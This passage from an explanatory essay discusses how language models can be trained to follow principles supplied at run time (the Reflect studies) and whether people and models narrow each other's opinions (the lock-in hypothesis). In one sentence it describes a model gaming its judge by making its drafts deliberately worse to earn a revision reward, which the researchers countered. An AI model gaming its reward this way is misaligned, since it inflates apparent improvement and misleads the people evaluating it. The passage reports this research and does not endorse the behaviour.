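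Qiu, Ismail and their co-authors explain why this often makes answers more accurate. The model has already learned much about which answers belong together from its original training, and the process brings this out. Their guarantee applies to questions that have correct answers, and it depends on the quality of the original training. Brandt's objection that a set of beliefs can be coherent and still be fiction therefore applies here too. A model trained on the books of 1765 would probably rate a husband's control of property and a wife's duty of obedience as highly consistent with each other.

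The same analysis covers debates in which two copies of a model argue opposite sides and keep revising their arguments in reply to each other. Qiu, Ismail and their co-authors show that such a debate is another search for coherence. It can help a model find inconsistencies, but Popper wanted critics who make different mistakes, and two copies of one model tend to make the same ones.

### Training models to follow new principles

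If developers train principles into a model, changing them takes more training. A model could instead receive its principles when people use it, usually through a system prompt, which is written instructions the model receives before the user's question. A hospital and a school could then give the same model different principles, and either could change them within hours.

Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect*, added steps to the system prompt. The model drafts an answer using the principles and scores the draft from 1 to 5 on each one. If any score is below 3, it criticises the draft and rewrites it. The researchers take the principles as given and do not say which are correct.

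The same researchers then trained models to go through these steps unprompted. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used five models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of leading companies. The training drew on a pool of 125 principles, such as being friendly or presenting information in a way that suits the reader's age. Each training question came with its own random selection from the pool, so a model could not do well by learning one list.

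Each model first learned the format from examples written mostly by a larger model. It then practised by trial and error, and another AI, acting as judge, rewarded it when its revised answer was better than its draft. A model could earn that reward by making its drafts worse, so the judge also compared each draft with an answer from the model as it was before training.

The main test used 16 principles that did not appear in training. A different AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared pairs of answers and chose the one that followed the principles better. The trained models won between 82.5 and 94.7 per cent of comparisons with their untrained versions given a system prompt, and between 66.8 and 86.9 per cent of comparisons with untrained versions that went through the steps of *Reflect*.

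Part of the second advantage came from the trained models revising more often. They revised their drafts more than 90 per cent of the time, while the prompted models did so 21 to 99 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The researchers therefore also compared the two on just the questions where both had revised.

| Model | Win rate against *Reflect* prompting, all questions | Win rate where both versions revised |
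|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 66.8% | 55.0% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.5% | 58.6% |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 82.2% | 64.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.0% | 76.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 86.9% | 82.9% |

For the two Olmo models, the remaining advantage is too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate for the larger one is rough, because there were only 70 questions on which both it and its prompted version revised their drafts. A prompted model revises only when it notices a fault in its draft, so training may still have helped the larger model, mainly by making it act on faults it would otherwise have left alone.

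The results were weaker in medicine and finance, which the training had not covered. Win rates against a system prompt ranged from 63.0 to 90.5 per cent in medicine and from 51.5 to 82.4 per cent in finance, where the Mistral model did no better than chance. All five trained models committed significantly fewer serious violations of the main test's principles than with a system prompt alone, and four of the five committed significantly fewer than with the *Reflect* steps.

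Since an AI judge produced most of these numbers, the researchers hired 162 people to check it. On the same answers, a majority of people preferred the trained model 85.3 per cent of the time, and the judge preferred it 91.3 per cent of the time. This supports the main finding but suggests that the judge may have slightly overrated the trained model. The human comparisons used answers from the Tulu model, which had the highest win rates on the main test, so they are weaker evidence about the other models. Written principles also need interpretation, whether a court or a language model applies them, and people often disagreed about which answer followed the principles better.

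Bell and colleagues tested how well models comply with principles that someone else has changed, but not whether the changes were improvements. If a hospital replaced a good principle with a worse one, the model would follow the worse one just as closely. Compliance still matters, because people can hardly learn from a new principle if their models don't follow it. But it is only the last step of a revision, after somebody has noticed a problem, persuaded others and written the new rule. An experiment on the earlier steps might give a group of people and a model a faulty principle, without telling them it was faulty, and measure whether those it harmed could get it changed.

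When the researchers supplied a harmful constitution, the trained and untrained models both complied with harmful requests in less than half a per cent of cases. On a separate set of harmful requests accompanied by harmful instructions, the trained model complied with 1.9 per cent and the untrained one with 3.1 per cent. The earlier safety training evidently still applied under the new principles. This is reassuring, but it also limits openness, because the people using the model can't revise some of its values. It matters who sets that limit, because developers who thought it harmful to turn a wife against her husband might have built a model that refused the principles of 1882 just as reliably as these models refused harmful ones.

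The method also gives people no explicit way to say which principle should win when two conflict. Many moral reforms change the priority among principles and leave the principles as they are. To make such a change in these models, people would have to reword the principles and hope that the model weighed them as intended.

Long use of the method could also make principles harder to remove. In their earlier work with prompts, Bell and colleagues found that the drafts and revisions it produces are useful training data. A model trained on them follows the principles better from the start, which saves computing. But if a hospital adopted a principle as an experiment, this training could make it part of the model's ordinary behaviour, and it would stay there after the hospital deleted it from the written list. Dewey described something similar in people, who keep a custom after forgetting the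 reason for it.

### Do people and models narrow each other's opinions?

All these designs need people to keep supplying criticism that the AI doesn't already contain. That criticism could run out without anybody intending it. Language models learn opinions from people, people take advice from the models, and developers train the next models on what those people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* whether this loop could entrench a belief until the alternatives disappear.

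The first step is a mathematical model in which a group of people and one AI try to estimate some quantity. Everyone makes their own noisy measurements, and after each round the AI combines the people's estimates and reports the result to them. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what she told the AI. So she counts her own opinion twice, and the AI then includes her strengthened opinion in its next report.

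The outcome depends on three numbers. N − 1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means that they trust the other as much as themselves. Suppose one person makes an unlucky measurement. The AI adopts it with weight λ₁ and passes it to everyone, and they adopt it with weight λ₂ and send it back. On each round trip, its influence is multiplied by

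(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

If the product is 0.9, almost nothing is left of the early mistake after a hundred round trips. If it is 1.1, the mistake's influence grows nearly 14,000-fold (1.1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13,781), and fresh measurements can't outweigh it because they accumulate only at a steady rate. Qiu and his co-authors prove that the group finds the truth when the product is below 1 and settles on a falsehood when it is above 1. In all 15 of their simulations with a product of 1.1, the group became confident of a wrong value.

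With 100 people, the product exceeds 1 as soon as both weights exceed 0.1, provided the weight the AI gives each person doesn't shrink as the group grows. If the AI instead averaged their views, each person would get a weight of 0.01, and the product would be 100 × 0.01 × λ₂, which is λ₂. The group would then go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and his co-authors acknowledge that trust tends to shrink as a group grows. The danger is therefore greatest where people have little evidence of their own and defer to an AI that seems well informed. Many people are in that position on moral questions they have never had to face.

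The mathematical model assumes that there is a true value, which a group can fail to find. If moral questions have right answers, the model applies to them directly. If they don't, a group can't converge on a falsehood, but it can still lose the rival views it would need to change its mind. In their other studies, Qiu and his co-authors used loss of diversity as the sign of lock-in, which makes sense whether or not moral questions have right answers.

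They next simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model played 100 people with opinions taken from an internet forum where users invite others to change their minds. The four topics included whether population decline would be good for young people, and how history would view the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire earlier. The same model also played an expert authority, which read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. The simulated people then updated their views according to how much the researchers had told them to trust the authority. On the Ginsburg question, they began in two opposing camps and held almost the same opinion after 200 rounds.

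The researchers built the trust into the simulation, and the simulated people couldn't talk to one another or learn from anything that happened to them. So the simulation shows how opinions might narrow, but it is weak evidence of how often they do. It is better evidence about one safeguard in the design that protects moral inquiry, the rule against steering people's opinions. That rule would not have stopped the authority, which pushed no view of its own and only summarised what people already thought.

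Finally, they looked at WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and GPT models. The range of ideas in people's messages fell suddenly after some new versions were released, and stayed lower. In other cases it rose over time, perhaps because people had found more uses for the models. The sudden falls fit the hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or lead people to use it for different tasks. People's messages can also narrow without their beliefs narrowing, since someone who starts using a model mainly for spreadsheets may still hold the same views on marriage.
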